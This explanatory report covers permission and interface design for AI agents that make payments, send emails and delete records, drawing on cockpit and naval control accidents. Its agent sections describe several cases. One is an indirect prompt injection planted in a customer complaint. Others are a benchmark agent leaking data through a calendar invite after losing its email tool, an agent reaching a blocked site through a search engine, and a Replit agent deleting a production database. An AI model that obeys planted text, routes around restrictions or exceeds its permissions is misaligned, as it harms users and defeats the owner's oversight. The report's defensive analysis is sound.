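# Interfaces and Permissions for AI Agents That Take Consequential Actions

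## Agents, tool calls and consequential actions

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps. A language model alone produces only text, but one connected to a payment system, a mailing list or a database can make payments, send emails and delete records, so its mistakes can directly affect somebody's bank account or inbox. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) traces much of the security problem with agents to this shift from producing text to taking actions. Programmers took up agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 actions by its customers' agents and found that nearly half were in software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce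 each made up a few per cent at most.

The owner of a small, hypothetical online lamp shop has connected an agent to the shop's payment provider, mailing list and order database. One Monday the agent refunds a customer $40 for a broken lamp, emails 2,000 customers about new delivery times and deletes 10,000 old order records.

### The path of a tool call

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request, known as a tool call, consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. For the $40 refund, the model might name `refund_payment` and give an order number, the amount 40 and the currency as arguments, and other software would then move the money.

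The model receives only a developer's definition of the tool, not the code behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside software, requires the definition to include a unique name and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. Developers normally add a plain-language description. If the code also cancels the customer's whole order and the description omits this, the model cannot detect it before making the call.

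Before a call takes effect, software outside the model can check it against permission rules, which are stored decisions to allow, ask about or deny a class of actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a call can pass through up to six such checks. If the shop's rules require asking about refunds, the software holds the call and either shows the owner a confirmation prompt or sends the call to an automated reviewer, a model that decides in the owner's place. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can choose such a reviewer; when it refuses a call, the software tells the main agent to find a safer path or to stop and ask. An automated reviewer is now the default on several Claude Code plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

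Once the call is permitted, the shop's software sends it to the payment provider, which moves the money. The result comes back to the model as text, such as a confirmation number or an error. The model processes this text and either issues another tool call or finishes. This loop may run twice or several hundred times in one task.

Who runs the tool determines where the check can happen. The developer's own software runs most tools and can inspect each call before running it. Anthropic runs a few others, such as web search, on its own servers, and those operations have usually finished by the time the developer's software sees the request.

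### Two interfaces

A tool call involves two interfaces, which writing about agents often conflates. The agent acts on the world through the first, which consists of the tools, their arguments and the results they return. A person directs and checks the agent through the second, which consists of the written request, the permission settings, the confirmation prompt, the stop button and the record of past actions. Course slides from UT Austin reduce the settings on this second interface to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask?

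*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open. Fifteen let users approve individual actions while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written policies.

The shop owner sees the agent's action only as the second interface presents it. A prompt that reads "Send the delivery update?" omits the two most important facts, the list of recipients and the text of the update. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command is more informative. Anthropic's example shows a short description, "Run the test suite", above the literal command, `npm test`. The Model Context Protocol recommends that software show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, and that a human always be able to deny the call. These are only recommendations, so whoever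 builds the product decides how to design the second interface.

### What makes an action consequential

An action is consequential if getting it wrong would cause harm that is large, hard to reverse or borne by other people. The shop's three actions differ in how large the harm would be, how hard it would be to reverse and who would bear it.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the shop reverse it? | Who bears the harm |
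|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $40 | Small, with the amount as its ceiling | In part: the shop can ask for the money back | Mostly the shop |
| Email to 2,000 customers | Slight for a wrong date, large if the text exposes private data | No: the shop can only send a correction | The customers, then the shop |
| Deletion of 10,000 records | None if nobody needs them, severe if they back up tax returns or open claims | Only from a complete copy | The shop, and customers with open claims |

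The column on reversal needs the most care. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The state must have been recorded in full, the actor must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The email fails the third condition on delivery, which is why Waghmare and Sufi place messages to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even when the sender can delete the stored copy.

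The deletion might meet all three conditions or fail the first, depending on whether the shop has a backup. The call's arguments don't show this. A shop with a backup would lose an afternoon, while a shop without one would lose its accounts. Restoring even a good backup carries a risk. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files from saved copies in their tests, they wiped out changes that other people had made since.

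The shop can compensate for a mistaken refund more easily than it can restore the earlier state. It can ask the customer to pay again, but this may leave it with a processing fee and an annoyed customer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) supports treating the email as harder to reverse than the refund. On its scale, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, while bounded transactions, such as blocking a card, are partially reversible.

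These ratings are all judgments, not measurements. Sufi, working largely from an AI system's suggestions, rated 148 software tools that already had draft ratings in the scheme's registry, and the two ratings matched for only 75 of them. Much of the disagreement was over what to count, such as whether an outsider might see the change.

Other schemes weigh the dimensions differently. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses reversibility and impact. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties and puts reversibility first, on the ground that an error does less damage if it can be undone. Neither separately considers who bears the harm. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) does, in a seven-level scale for grading what an agent did under attack. The scale ranks any effect on another party above any irreversible effect on the user alone.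 That ordering goes too far for the shop, because it ignores the size of the effect. A stray calendar invitation to a supplier would rank above the loss of the shop's only order history.

Still, there is good reason to ask who bears the harm. Only the owner chose to hand work to an agent, and the 2,000 customers cannot see its settings, answer its prompts or stop it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that a customer must be able to correct a record without access to an employee's agent console.

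Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, which would be about 8,000 calls, and gave an email to a customer as its example. The estimate is rough because Claude assigned the labels, the sample covers one provider around the turn of 2026, and counting by call gives extra weight to coding agents, which make many small edits in a row. A shop's agent could easily have a higher share. But if the true figure is anywhere near 1%, a person who must approve every call will spend nearly all of their effort on harmless ones, and their attention will decline, a problem known as approval fatigue.

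### Three ways an action goes wrong

Sometimes the agent attempts what the owner wanted but makes a mistake. When asked to issue a refund, it might read $40.00 as $4,000. When asked to delete old orders, it might pick the wrong cut-off date and delete last year's orders as well.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, such as sending an email when the user asked only for a draft. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems. Error and overreach are harder to tell apart when the request is vague. "Clear out the old records" leaves the cutoff age unspecified, and a better model would not help if the user never stated it anywhere.

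The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in external content that the system retrieves. For example, a complaint to the shop might contain an instruction to forward the customer list to a certain address. The assistant has to read complaints to do its job, and models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted, as the Model Context Protocol project concedes on its blog (2026).

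Owiredu-Ashley tested this on simulated email, calendar and file tools. In one set of runs, injected text succeeded against GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, 40% of the time. Removing the agent's dangerous tools reduced the benchmark's count of successes to zero. But in one of those runs, the agent no longer had an email tool, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and delivered the content that way. The benchmark did not detect this. Three newer models carried out none of the injected actions even without a defence. That is encouraging, but the result covers one kind of attack on one set of tasks, and a real attacker can keep trying new wording.

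A payment provider cannot tell whether an agent issued a $4,000 refund because it misread a decimal point, decided to be generous or obeyed a stranger's email, since the tool call has the same name and arguments in each case. A limit on refunds therefore works against all three causes, while training the model to resist injected text works against only the last.

### Instructions, enforcement and sandboxes

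The owner could instruct the agent in its prompt never to refund more than $50 without asking first. Models follow such instructions much of the time. But the instruction is text that the model has to interpret, so it is liable to fail when the model misreads the situation or an injected message contradicts it, which are the cases where the owner needs it.

Enforcement means that software outside the model blocks actions the rules do not permit. If the shop's refund software rejects every refund above $50 that the owner has not approved, the model cannot issue one, whatever it has read or concluded. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, written instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. Wang and colleagues compare policies written in ordinary language to asking the agent to promise to behave. Labels on tools are no guarantee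 either, because a developer can mark a tool "read-only" even if it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol therefore treats such labels as hints and directs anyone who needs a guarantee to network controls or a sandbox.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files an agent's commands can change and which network addresses they can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex's usual setting, the agent can edit files and run routine commands in its project folder but must request approval to go further. Any program that the agent starts inherits the same limits. A guide from the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code applies its permission rules within its own process, before a tool runs, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits regardless of what the command does.

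Sandboxes need upkeep because somebody must configure each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out. The bigger problem for the shop is that its sandbox has to leave the connection to the payment provider open for any refund to go through, and that connection allows a $4,000 refund as readily as a $40 one. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but rules, people and reviewers must determine whether a particular action within reach is the right one.

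OpenAI runs Codex on the principle that everyday low-risk actions should proceed without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review. To sort actions this way, the software or the person has to know what a call will do. The shop's refund tool can only issue refunds, while a command line does whatever the agent's code makes it do. Should each control for a high-stakes action have one fixed effect, like a dedicated cockpit switch, or can its effect safely depend on a mode, a menu or code that the agent writes at the time? Which principles for such controls, worked out in aviation and technology studies, still hold when nobody can list the steps of the task beforehand?

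## Fixed and reconfigurable controls in cockpits and on ships

Aircraft designers have worked with fixed and reconfigurable controls for decades, and accident investigators have recorded in detail what happens when pilots misjudge them. A fixed, or dedicated, control performs one function, like a switch that only turns on the landing lights. Reconfigurable controls are either multifunction or moded. A multifunction control performs several functions, and the pilot chooses one through a page or menu on a screen. A moded control, often a lever or pedal, does different things depending on the state of the aircraft but always looks the same, unlike an on-screen key, whose label can change with its function.

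### Why cockpits moved away from dedicated controls

The first reason to use reconfigurable controls is limited panel space. Victor Riley, a human-factors consultant, writes in Aviation Today that avionics often have far more functions than a panel has space for controls, so many controls must serve several functions. A touchscreen takes up only the area of its display, however many functions it controls. Software can also rearrange on-screen controls in ways that physical knobs and switches do not allow, according to *Controls for Flight Deck Systems* (2011), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers.

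Reconfigurable controls save space but usually demand more of the pilot's time and attention. A function that once took one push of a button in a familiar place may now take several steps through menus, with the pilot's eyes on the screen. Airlines have had this problem since the 1970s, when the multifunction control and display unit (MCDU), a small screen with a keypad for entering routes and other flight data, was introduced. In *When Does the MCDU Interface Work Well*, Sherry, Polson and colleagues describe the unit as a recognised source of trouble for pilots moving to computerised cockpits, and report that several manufacturers had committed to replacing it with graphical screens.

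Moded controls, by contrast, developed as autopilots took over more of the flying and pilots came to share control of the rudder, the engines and the other moving parts with software. The pedals and levers stayed where they were, but their effect now depended on what the autopilot was doing.

### Mode errors

A mode error occurs when someone takes an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Riley gives the everyday example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player and turns off the television instead. Some people get so tired of this that they go back to separate remotes, despite the clutter.

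In an aircraft, the same slip can be hard to notice. When the MD-80 airliner first entered service, pilots would select a target altitude and then adjust the rate of climb to level off more smoothly. Adjusting the rate switched the autopilot into a mode that held a constant rate of climb and had no target altitude, so the aircraft flew through the altitude the pilot had chosen. The pilots had no reason to expect that changing the climb rate would cancel the target altitude, though an engineer could defend the design because holding a rate and stopping at a height are separate tasks.

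Some modes change without any action by the pilot. In certain aircraft, if the radio signal that guides the approach drops out, the autopilot holds the current rate of descent so that the aircraft will be in the right place when the signal returns. If the pilots do not notice, the aircraft keeps descending until it hits the ground. Riley attributes the crash of a China Northern MD-82 at Urumqi to an autopilot that disconnected during the approach, then reconnected in a mode that held a descent of 800 feet per minute.

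Training only partly solves the problem because pilots have so many rules to learn. Researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado counted 289 rules governing changes between vertical modes on another airliner, the MD-11. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them.

After examining pilots' understanding of cockpit automation for NASA in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Nadine Sarter and David Woods used simulators to test whether pilots could anticipate such behaviour. One test concerned the Airbus A320's thrust lever, which selects a mode while the autothrottle is adjusting engine power automatically and sets thrust directly when the autothrottle is off. If a pilot abandons a landing below 100 feet, the autothrottle disengages, so the same push of the lever commands full thrust.

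Only one of 18 pilots flew the manoeuvre without exceeding the speed limit for the wing flaps, and he did it by switching off all the automation. Five let the aircraft reach its maximum operating speed near the ground. Sarter and Woods chose situations they knew were counterintuitive, so these figures are weak evidence of how often pilots make mode errors on ordinary flights. But they show that qualified pilots can fly an aircraft without knowing how one of its main controls behaves in a rare case.

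### Air Inter 148 and the number 33

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg hit a mountainside, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. (Riley gives the year as 1991.) The A320's pilots used a single knob to set either the angle of descent or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The display showed the angle in degrees and the rate in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

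To compare the two, multiply the aircraft's speed over the ground by the tangent of the angle. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so:

descent rate in feet per minute = ground speed in knots × 101.3 × tan(angle)

At an assumed ground speed of 150 to 190 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 to 1,110 feet per minute. An aircraft set to 3,300 feet per minute would descend three to four times as fast as intended, at an angle of 10 to 12 degrees.

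Riley presents the accident as a plain mode error, in which the crew believed they were setting an angle. The French inquiry could not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast, though it treated confusion between the modes as a leading explanation. The aircraft also lacked a system to warn the crew of approaching terrain, so the knob was at most one of several causes.

Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed in four digits, which makes "-3300" hard to mistake for "-3.3". The knob kept both of its functions. The clearer display removed much of the danger from this particular error and cost far less than a second knob would have, although a pilot who never looks at the display can still make the mistake.

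### Munich, 2011

On 3 November 2011, the crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landing at Munich encountered two moded controls within seconds of each other. Aviation Today's *The Role of Moded Input Devices in Airliner Accidents* uses the landing as its main example, and the German accident investigation bureau, BFU (2018), reconstructed it in detail.

The captain had chosen an automatic landing. The autopilot was following the localizer, a radio signal that marks the centre line of the runway. A smaller jet taking off ahead disturbed the signal. When the 777 was about 50 feet above the runway, it began to bank slowly to the left, reaching 3.5 degrees.

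The captain told investigators that he noticed the bank and pressed the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, which normally make the aircraft abandon the landing and climb away. The buttons had no effect because the left wheels had already touched the runway, and the software deactivates go-around mode on the ground. It does this when the calculated height of the landing gear is below two feet and a sensor detects weight on either the left or the right wheels.

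The autopilot now used the rudder and the nose wheel to follow the same disturbed signal along the ground. The aircraft ran off the left edge of the runway roughly eight seconds after touching down, judging by the distances and speeds the BFU recorded. Both pilots pushed their right pedals to steer back, but the autopilot overrode them.

According to Aviation Today, the autopilot disconnects only when the pilots' combined force on the pedals exceeds 48 pounds. The BFU's figures are consistent with this. It recorded maximum forces of 23 pounds on the captain's side and 41 on the co-pilot's when the autopilot disconnected, for a total of 64. By then the pilots were pressing hard to the right. The aircraft swung about 40 degrees, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the far side, 42 seconds after passing the runway threshold. The BFU found no injuries among the 162 people on board.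 Aviation Today mentions minor injuries from an evacuation, but according to the official account, the passengers left by stairs.

The Munich incident suggests that fixed controls are not always enough. Each control column had a switch for disconnecting the autopilot, and the pilots could have pushed the thrust levers forward by hand. The case summary *B773, Munich Germany, 2011* notes that they did neither. The captain had more than 12,000 flying hours, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Each pilot probably spent the few seconds available on a control that had always worked before. The BFU listed the crew's confusion among the immediate causes, along with the disturbed signal and the decision to land automatically when conditions on the ground made that unsafe.

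In August 2016, the pilots of an Emirates 777 at Dubai also tried the switches too late. They attempted a go-around after the aircraft had touched down, and the same logic had disabled them, FlightGlobal reports. The BFU published its Munich report more than two years after the Dubai accident.

### What the moded-input study recommends

The research behind the Aviation Today article later appeared in a journal as *Alert! The Appearance of Moded Input Devices in the Modern Airliner Cockpit* (Sherry, Mauro and Donnelly, 2022). The paper found that a control can be moded because software disables it, because it behaves differently in another state, or because automation overrides the pilot's command. At Munich, software disabled the go-around buttons and overrode the pedals. The A320's thrust lever behaves differently in different states, as does a side-stick that usually prevents the aircraft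 from flying too slowly but loses that protection in rare circumstances.

Pilots have to remember the conditions for all of this, but the conditions are so rare that a pilot may meet them only in training, or never. Aviation Today reports that none of the moded devices in the study had an indicator on it. At best, pilots could work out a device's state from a code elsewhere in the cockpit, if they thought to look for it and remembered what it meant.

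The study's first recommendation is to avoid making a control moded unless it is absolutely necessary. If designers can't avoid it, they should show the current mode prominently and be required to get a written waiver from the programme manager and the regulator. The waiver would ensure that the training material and procedures describe the exception.

A prominent indicator is hard to provide. Pilots do not normally look at the thrust levers or pedals during a landing, so they could miss a light on those controls. Designers would have to decide whether a green light meant "working" or "in its usual mode". A light that stayed on would also break the convention that cockpit lights come on only when a pilot needs to act. The article therefore accepts that a complete ban may be impractical.

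The waiver seems the strongest proposal because it requires someone to justify an exception before pilots have to deal with it. But accident cases alone cannot show how much safer a cockpit with fewer moded controls would be, because they leave out flights where a lockout or an override prevented an accident.

The lockout at Munich kept the go-around switch from working when the captain wanted it, but such lockouts exist for good reason, as another accident suggests. In February 2019, the first officer of an Atlas Air Boeing 767 freighter accidentally brushed the go-around switch, and the aircraft dived into Trinity Bay in Texas. The FAA issued a safety alert about accidental activation in 2021, according to Informa Markets' *A systematic failure*. Giving a switch a fixed effect doesn't prevent people from triggering it by accident.

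### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On a ship's bridge, software can also move a control from one sailor to another. On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's touchscreen consoles could pass control of the rudder and engines between stations.

Shortly before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both course and speed. He ordered the crew to leave the steering with the helmsman and give the throttles to a sailor at the next console. During the transfer, the crew moved the steering as well, without realising it. The helmsman found that his controls had no effect and reported that the ship had lost steering, when it could still be steered from the other console.

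The transfer also returned the rudder to its central position. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep the ship on course, so the ship began to turn left. The captain then ordered a lower speed, but the touchscreen throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and the sailor slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept running at the old speed for more than a minute, which tightened the turn. The crew regained control of the steering about three minutes after the first report, too late to avoid the tanker.

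The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It named the steering mode as a contributing factor. The crew was using a backup manual mode that let one station take control of steering without the agreement of the station that had it. A sailor who understood the screens could have avoided the error, but the design allowed one mistaken transfer to leave the crew unsure who was steering.

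In 2019, after surveying its crews, the Navy announced that it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. With a pair of physical levers, sailors can easily see and feel that only one has moved. The change addresses the first mistake less directly. As long as software can reassign the steering, somebody still has to know which station has it, and that depends more on training and an agreed handover than on the design of the throttles.

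### The case for reconfigurable controls

The Apollo spacecraft shows why designers accept these risks. Its guidance computer had too many functions for the cabin to fit a separate switch for each, so the astronauts operated it with a 19-key keyboard. They entered a two-digit "verb" for the operation and a two-digit "noun" for the data. For example, verb 06 displayed values in decimal form, and noun 43 selected the spacecraft's latitude, longitude and altitude. Once astronauts had learned this system, they could use it for the whole mission.

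The keyboard also allowed mode errors. On Apollo 8 in 1968, Jim Lovell meant to select star 01 for a navigation sighting but selected program 01, a prelaunch program. The computer lost its record of the spacecraft's orientation, and Lovell had to restore it by sighting stars.

Yet the same flexibility saved a later mission. In 1971, a faulty contact in the lunar module of Apollo 14 kept sending the computer a false signal that an astronaut had pressed the abort button. That signal could have ended the landing during the descent. Don Eyles, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out a sequence of keystrokes that made the computer ignore the button, and the crew typed it in and landed. Because the abort button had one fixed effect, the crew needed a reconfigurable control to get around its failure.

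*The research of touch screen usability in civil aircraft cockpit* reviews earlier comparisons of touchscreens with the autopilot control panel, keypad unit, cursor and keyboard. In those comparisons, touchscreens improved pilots' performance and reduced their workload. The advantage was smaller when the screen was overhead or just below the windshield than when it was in front of the pilot or between the seats.

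A smooth screen is harder to use in a shaking cockpit, so the conditions of such tests matter. *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* compared touchscreens with keypads in a simple simulated flight without vibration or noise. The FAA regards multifunction controls as particularly susceptible to vibration, so tests without it are likely to overstate how well these controls work in flight.

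Riley's team at Honeywell tried something closer to the Apollo keyboard. Their Cockpit Control Language let pilots build commands in the form of air traffic control instructions. To cross a point called Farmington above a certain altitude, the pilot pressed a key marked CROSS and typed the point's code. The screen then labelled the keys beside it with words that could sensibly come next, such as ABOVE, AFTER and AT. The keys' functions kept changing, but each was labelled, and the choices followed a grammar that pilots already knew from their radio calls.

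Ten pilots planned a route and entered changes to it, using both this system and a modern graphical planning tool. They took about half as long with the command language as with the graphical tool, and one pilot could not finish with the graphical tool. Pilots could use the language after about 15 minutes of training and were entering complex procedures within an hour. Riley says a conventional flight management system takes hundreds of hours to learn.

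The sample was small, and Riley was assessing his own team's design. The test also compared two reconfigurable interfaces, so it cannot show whether either would work better than a panel of dedicated switches. Its most useful finding is that pilots could cope with keys that kept changing because the changes followed rules they had learned long before.

Boeing combined the two approaches in an autopilot panel that Riley also describes. Every physical control has one simple function, and a display shows the active target. The autopilot still has modes, but Boeing renamed and regrouped them around what pilots want to do, such as make an early or emergency descent. Riley expected the design to reduce training time and mode errors, though he gives no test results.

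### What the FAA asks of each kind of control

The FAA has two documents on the subject with nearly the same name. The 2011 circular is the established guidance, and it stands until the FAA issues a final version of its replacement, *Controls for Flightdeck Systems*, now a draft for public comment. The draft is undated but cites a document of 18 July 2025, so the FAA must have finished it after that. Both are guidance, so manufacturers may show in some other way that they meet the underlying regulations.

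Neither FAA document requires a dedicated switch for every critical function, but the FAA says a manufacturer that replaces a conventional control with a multifunction one should compare the two for performance and safety, and show that workload, errors and speed remain acceptable. Pilots should be able to identify what a control currently does quickly and accurately. Its label should describe what pressing it will do. For example, a button marked "Track Up" should switch the map to that view, not just indicate that the map is already in it.

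The draft adds a section on emergency controls, which pilots should be able to tell apart from all other controls. On helicopters, emergency controls must be red and marked with operating instructions. On large aeroplanes, they must be red or light up red when the aircraft detects a condition that calls for their use. Safeguards should prevent accidental use without blocking deliberate use.

The draft's guidance on menus gives emergency controls as an example of functions that belong at the top level, so the FAA would accept an emergency control on a screen as long as pilots do not have to search for it. The top-level page should fit on the display without scrolling, and the menu, or the control that opens it, should normally stay visible in a fixed place. Pilots should always be able to see which page they are on and should not have to memorise the menu structure to reach an option in time.

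Both documents list many physical measures against accidental operation, including covers, recessed switches, interlocks and knobs that turn only while the pilot pulls them out. The FAA advises against relying on a double click or a long press. Controls whose accidental operation could have worse consequences generally need stronger protection and more noticeable cues, but the protection must still leave the pilot enough time to act.

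A touchscreen cannot have a cover or a stiff spring, so the FAA suggests a confirmation step for safety-critical functions, such as asking pilots to confirm when they change the selected approach after activating one. The FAA tells designers to weigh each step against the extra work it creates. It also recommends a way to reverse a mistaken input, where appropriate.

Some of this guidance applies directly to what went wrong at Munich. Software may disable a control when using it would be inappropriate, but pilots should be able to distinguish a disabled control from an active one. The crew should also receive feedback when the system's response differs from what they commanded, if safe operation depends on that feedback. But the FAA excludes rudder pedals, thrust levers and related engine controls from both documents, so the guidance doesn't cover the pedals at Munich and probably doesn't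 cover the buttons on the levers. *Evaluation Issues for a Flight Deck Interface* (Mumaw, Haworth and colleagues, 2019) listed 40 ways a cockpit should support its crew and found that no certification rule covered some of them.

The FAA is most cautious about voice controls. In the draft, it says they can help when a pilot's hands and eyes are busy, especially in a single-pilot helicopter, but warns that misheard or rejected commands can demand more concentration. It adds that past helicopter projects have allowed speech to control only functions that were not required or had little effect on safety.

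## Fixed and reconfigurable tools for agents

An agent's refund tool is a fixed control, like the landing-light switch, and its command line is a reconfigurable one, like the Apollo keyboard. But the command line is more reconfigurable than the keyboard. An agent can write and run a new program mid-task, so nobody can have learned beforehand what it does.

### What the effect of a call depends on

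One formula covers switches, keyboards and tool calls:

effect = f(control, arguments, state)

For an agent, the control is the tool, and the arguments are the values the agent gives it. The state is everything else that influences the outcome, such as the mode, the web page on the screen, the rows in a database or a previously saved script. A tool call contains only the control and the arguments, so if its effect also depends on the state, whoever checks the call has to look the state up or guess. The effect of the go-around buttons at Munich also depended on the state.

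Engineers sometimes say that a good control is "one-to-one" with its effect. The phrase covers three different properties, and a tool can have some of them without the others.

A control has a constant effect if the same call does the same thing in every state, so that f(c, a, s₁) = f(c, a, s₂) for any states s₁ and s₂. Almost no useful tool meets this definition strictly. A refund tool, for example, should return an error if the customer has already been refunded. A more practical definition lets a call either have its stated effect or return an error and change nothing. A tool that switches the lamp shop's newsletter between "paused" and "active" fails even this definition, because the call that stops the mailing on Monday restarts it on Tuesday. Constant effects matter because they keep what a permission allows from changing over time, so if the shop owner allows refunds of up to $50 today,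 the rule will permit the same thing next month.

Denying an agent a tool prevents a harm only if that tool is the sole route to the harm, meaning that no other control can produce it. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes how developers at a software company found that blocking their agent's tool for deleting files would not stop it from deleting them through the shell, a program that runs typed commands. The agent in Owiredu-Ashley's tests that leaked content through a calendar invitation also used a route that its restrictions didn't cover.

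A control has listable effects if somebody can write down, before the agent starts, everything the control could do. The list can be long, provided it has clear limits, such as "any amount from one cent to the order total, paid to the card the customer used". The owner needs such a list to decide in advance which effects to allow and to check whether the rules leave any out; otherwise, the owner can only react to calls as they come.

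The newsletter tool's effects can be listed (there are two), but they aren't constant. If an agent's only tool is a shell, the shell is the sole route to everything, but that doesn't help the owner, who can't block refunds without blocking all the agent's other work. Cockpit designers care most about constant effects and don't worry that a pilot who finds the landing-light switch locked will look for another way to turn on the lights. An agent may well look for another way, so for agents a sole route matters at least as much as constant effects.

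### Four ways to refund $40

Suppose the agent has decided to refund $40 on order 1182. The kind of tool it uses determines what a checker (a program, a person or a second model) can find out before the refund happens.

| Tool | What the agent sends | What a checker can establish beforehand | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed refund tool, capped at the order total | Order 1182, amount 40, US dollars | The action, the recipient, the amount and the largest possible loss | Whether the lamp was really broken |
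| General database query | A statement that adds a row to a table of pending refunds | The table, the kind of change and, after a trial run, the number of rows | What other software will do with the new row |
| Shell or code interpreter | A command that runs a refund script | The text of the command and the limits of the sandbox | In general, what the script will do |
| Browser operated by clicks | A click at a point on the screen | The coordinates and what the page showed a moment earlier | For certain, what the click will do |

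A typed tool declares what kind of value each argument must be, so software can reject a malformed call before it runs. OpenCode, one of the coding agents in *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), checks calls to its file and shell tools this way. A schema can also set a fixed ceiling, such as $50 for a refund. But if the limit is the order total, the refund software has to look up the order and subtract any earlier refunds. Otherwise two $40 refunds would both pass on a $60 order.

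Even a perfect cap on refunds doesn't check the reason for a refund. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) lists, as one of the threats to agents that use tools, malicious arguments that fit the schema. A fraudster who never had a broken lamp can still get a $40 refund, though not a $4,000 one.

The database query works differently because the shop's database holds no money. The agent adds a row to a table, and a nightly program makes the payments listed in it. A checker can confirm that the statement adds one row. If the statement changes existing rows instead, the number of rows changed depends on the data, and a condition meant to match one customer might match 300. Software can run the statement provisionally, count the rows and cancel if the count looks wrong. This guards well against large mistakes inside the database, but it doesn't show how the nightly program will treat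 the new row.

The effect of a shell command such as `python refund.py 1182 40` depends on the script's current contents, which the agent may have edited, even though the command looks as clear as the typed call. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that a generated program can build new text and run it as code, which a call with a fixed schema cannot do. One tool's output can also flow directly into the code. The harmful instruction may therefore not exist yet when somebody reads the program. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method can predict the behaviour of every possible program.

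Checkers can still catch many obviously bad commands, but they can't provide firm limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that when an agent builds up its work step by step, protection typically comes from the operating system's permissions. Those permissions apply to files and network connections, not to actions such as refunds.

Clicks are the hardest actions to check. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes why a rule that lets an agent click only at the coordinates (246, 1023) would be useless. A click there might open an email on one page and delete it on another, and the layout shifts with screen size. A page can also change between the check and the click. Blocking particular actions doesn't help much either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

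### Why developers still give agents general tools

Developers can't build a tool for every task in advance. The shop owner might ask which customers bought the brass lamp in March and later complained about the cord. An agent can answer that with a single database query, but with typed tools it can do so only if a developer anticipated a similar question. The Zup developers called the shell both their most useful and their most dangerous tool.

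Tests show the benefit, though it varies with task difficulty. *MCPWorld* (2025) removed shell access from an agent that otherwise worked through a graphical interface. The agent's success rate fell from about 72% to 64% on tasks of medium difficulty, but changed by little more than two points on easy and hard tasks.

Two systems from 2024 shaped this discussion. SWE-agent, a coding agent, combined a shell with commands made for a language model, such as commands for opening and searching a file. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) treats it as the standard example of how a better interface can improve results without a better model. CodeAct instead had the model write code in place of structured tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised success by up to 20% and took 30% fewer turns on tasks that needed several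 tools. Special-purpose commands helped the model navigate a large codebase, and general code helped it combine many steps. Neither result shows which approach is better overall.

The main argument for letting agents write code, which developers often call code mode, is now that it lets them join steps together. *RubricRefine* (2026) defines code mode as a model writing executable code that can call tools, branch on their results and keep intermediate values. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests each person's expenses separately, reads more than 2,000 items and adds them up itself. In code mode, it writes one script that fetches the expenses, adds them up and returns only the names of the two or three people who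 overspent.

On complex research tasks, this cut the average number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) by 37% in Anthropic's tests, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose less, for example from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information. Anthropic tested its own product and published few details, so the exact figures may not carry over to other people's tasks.

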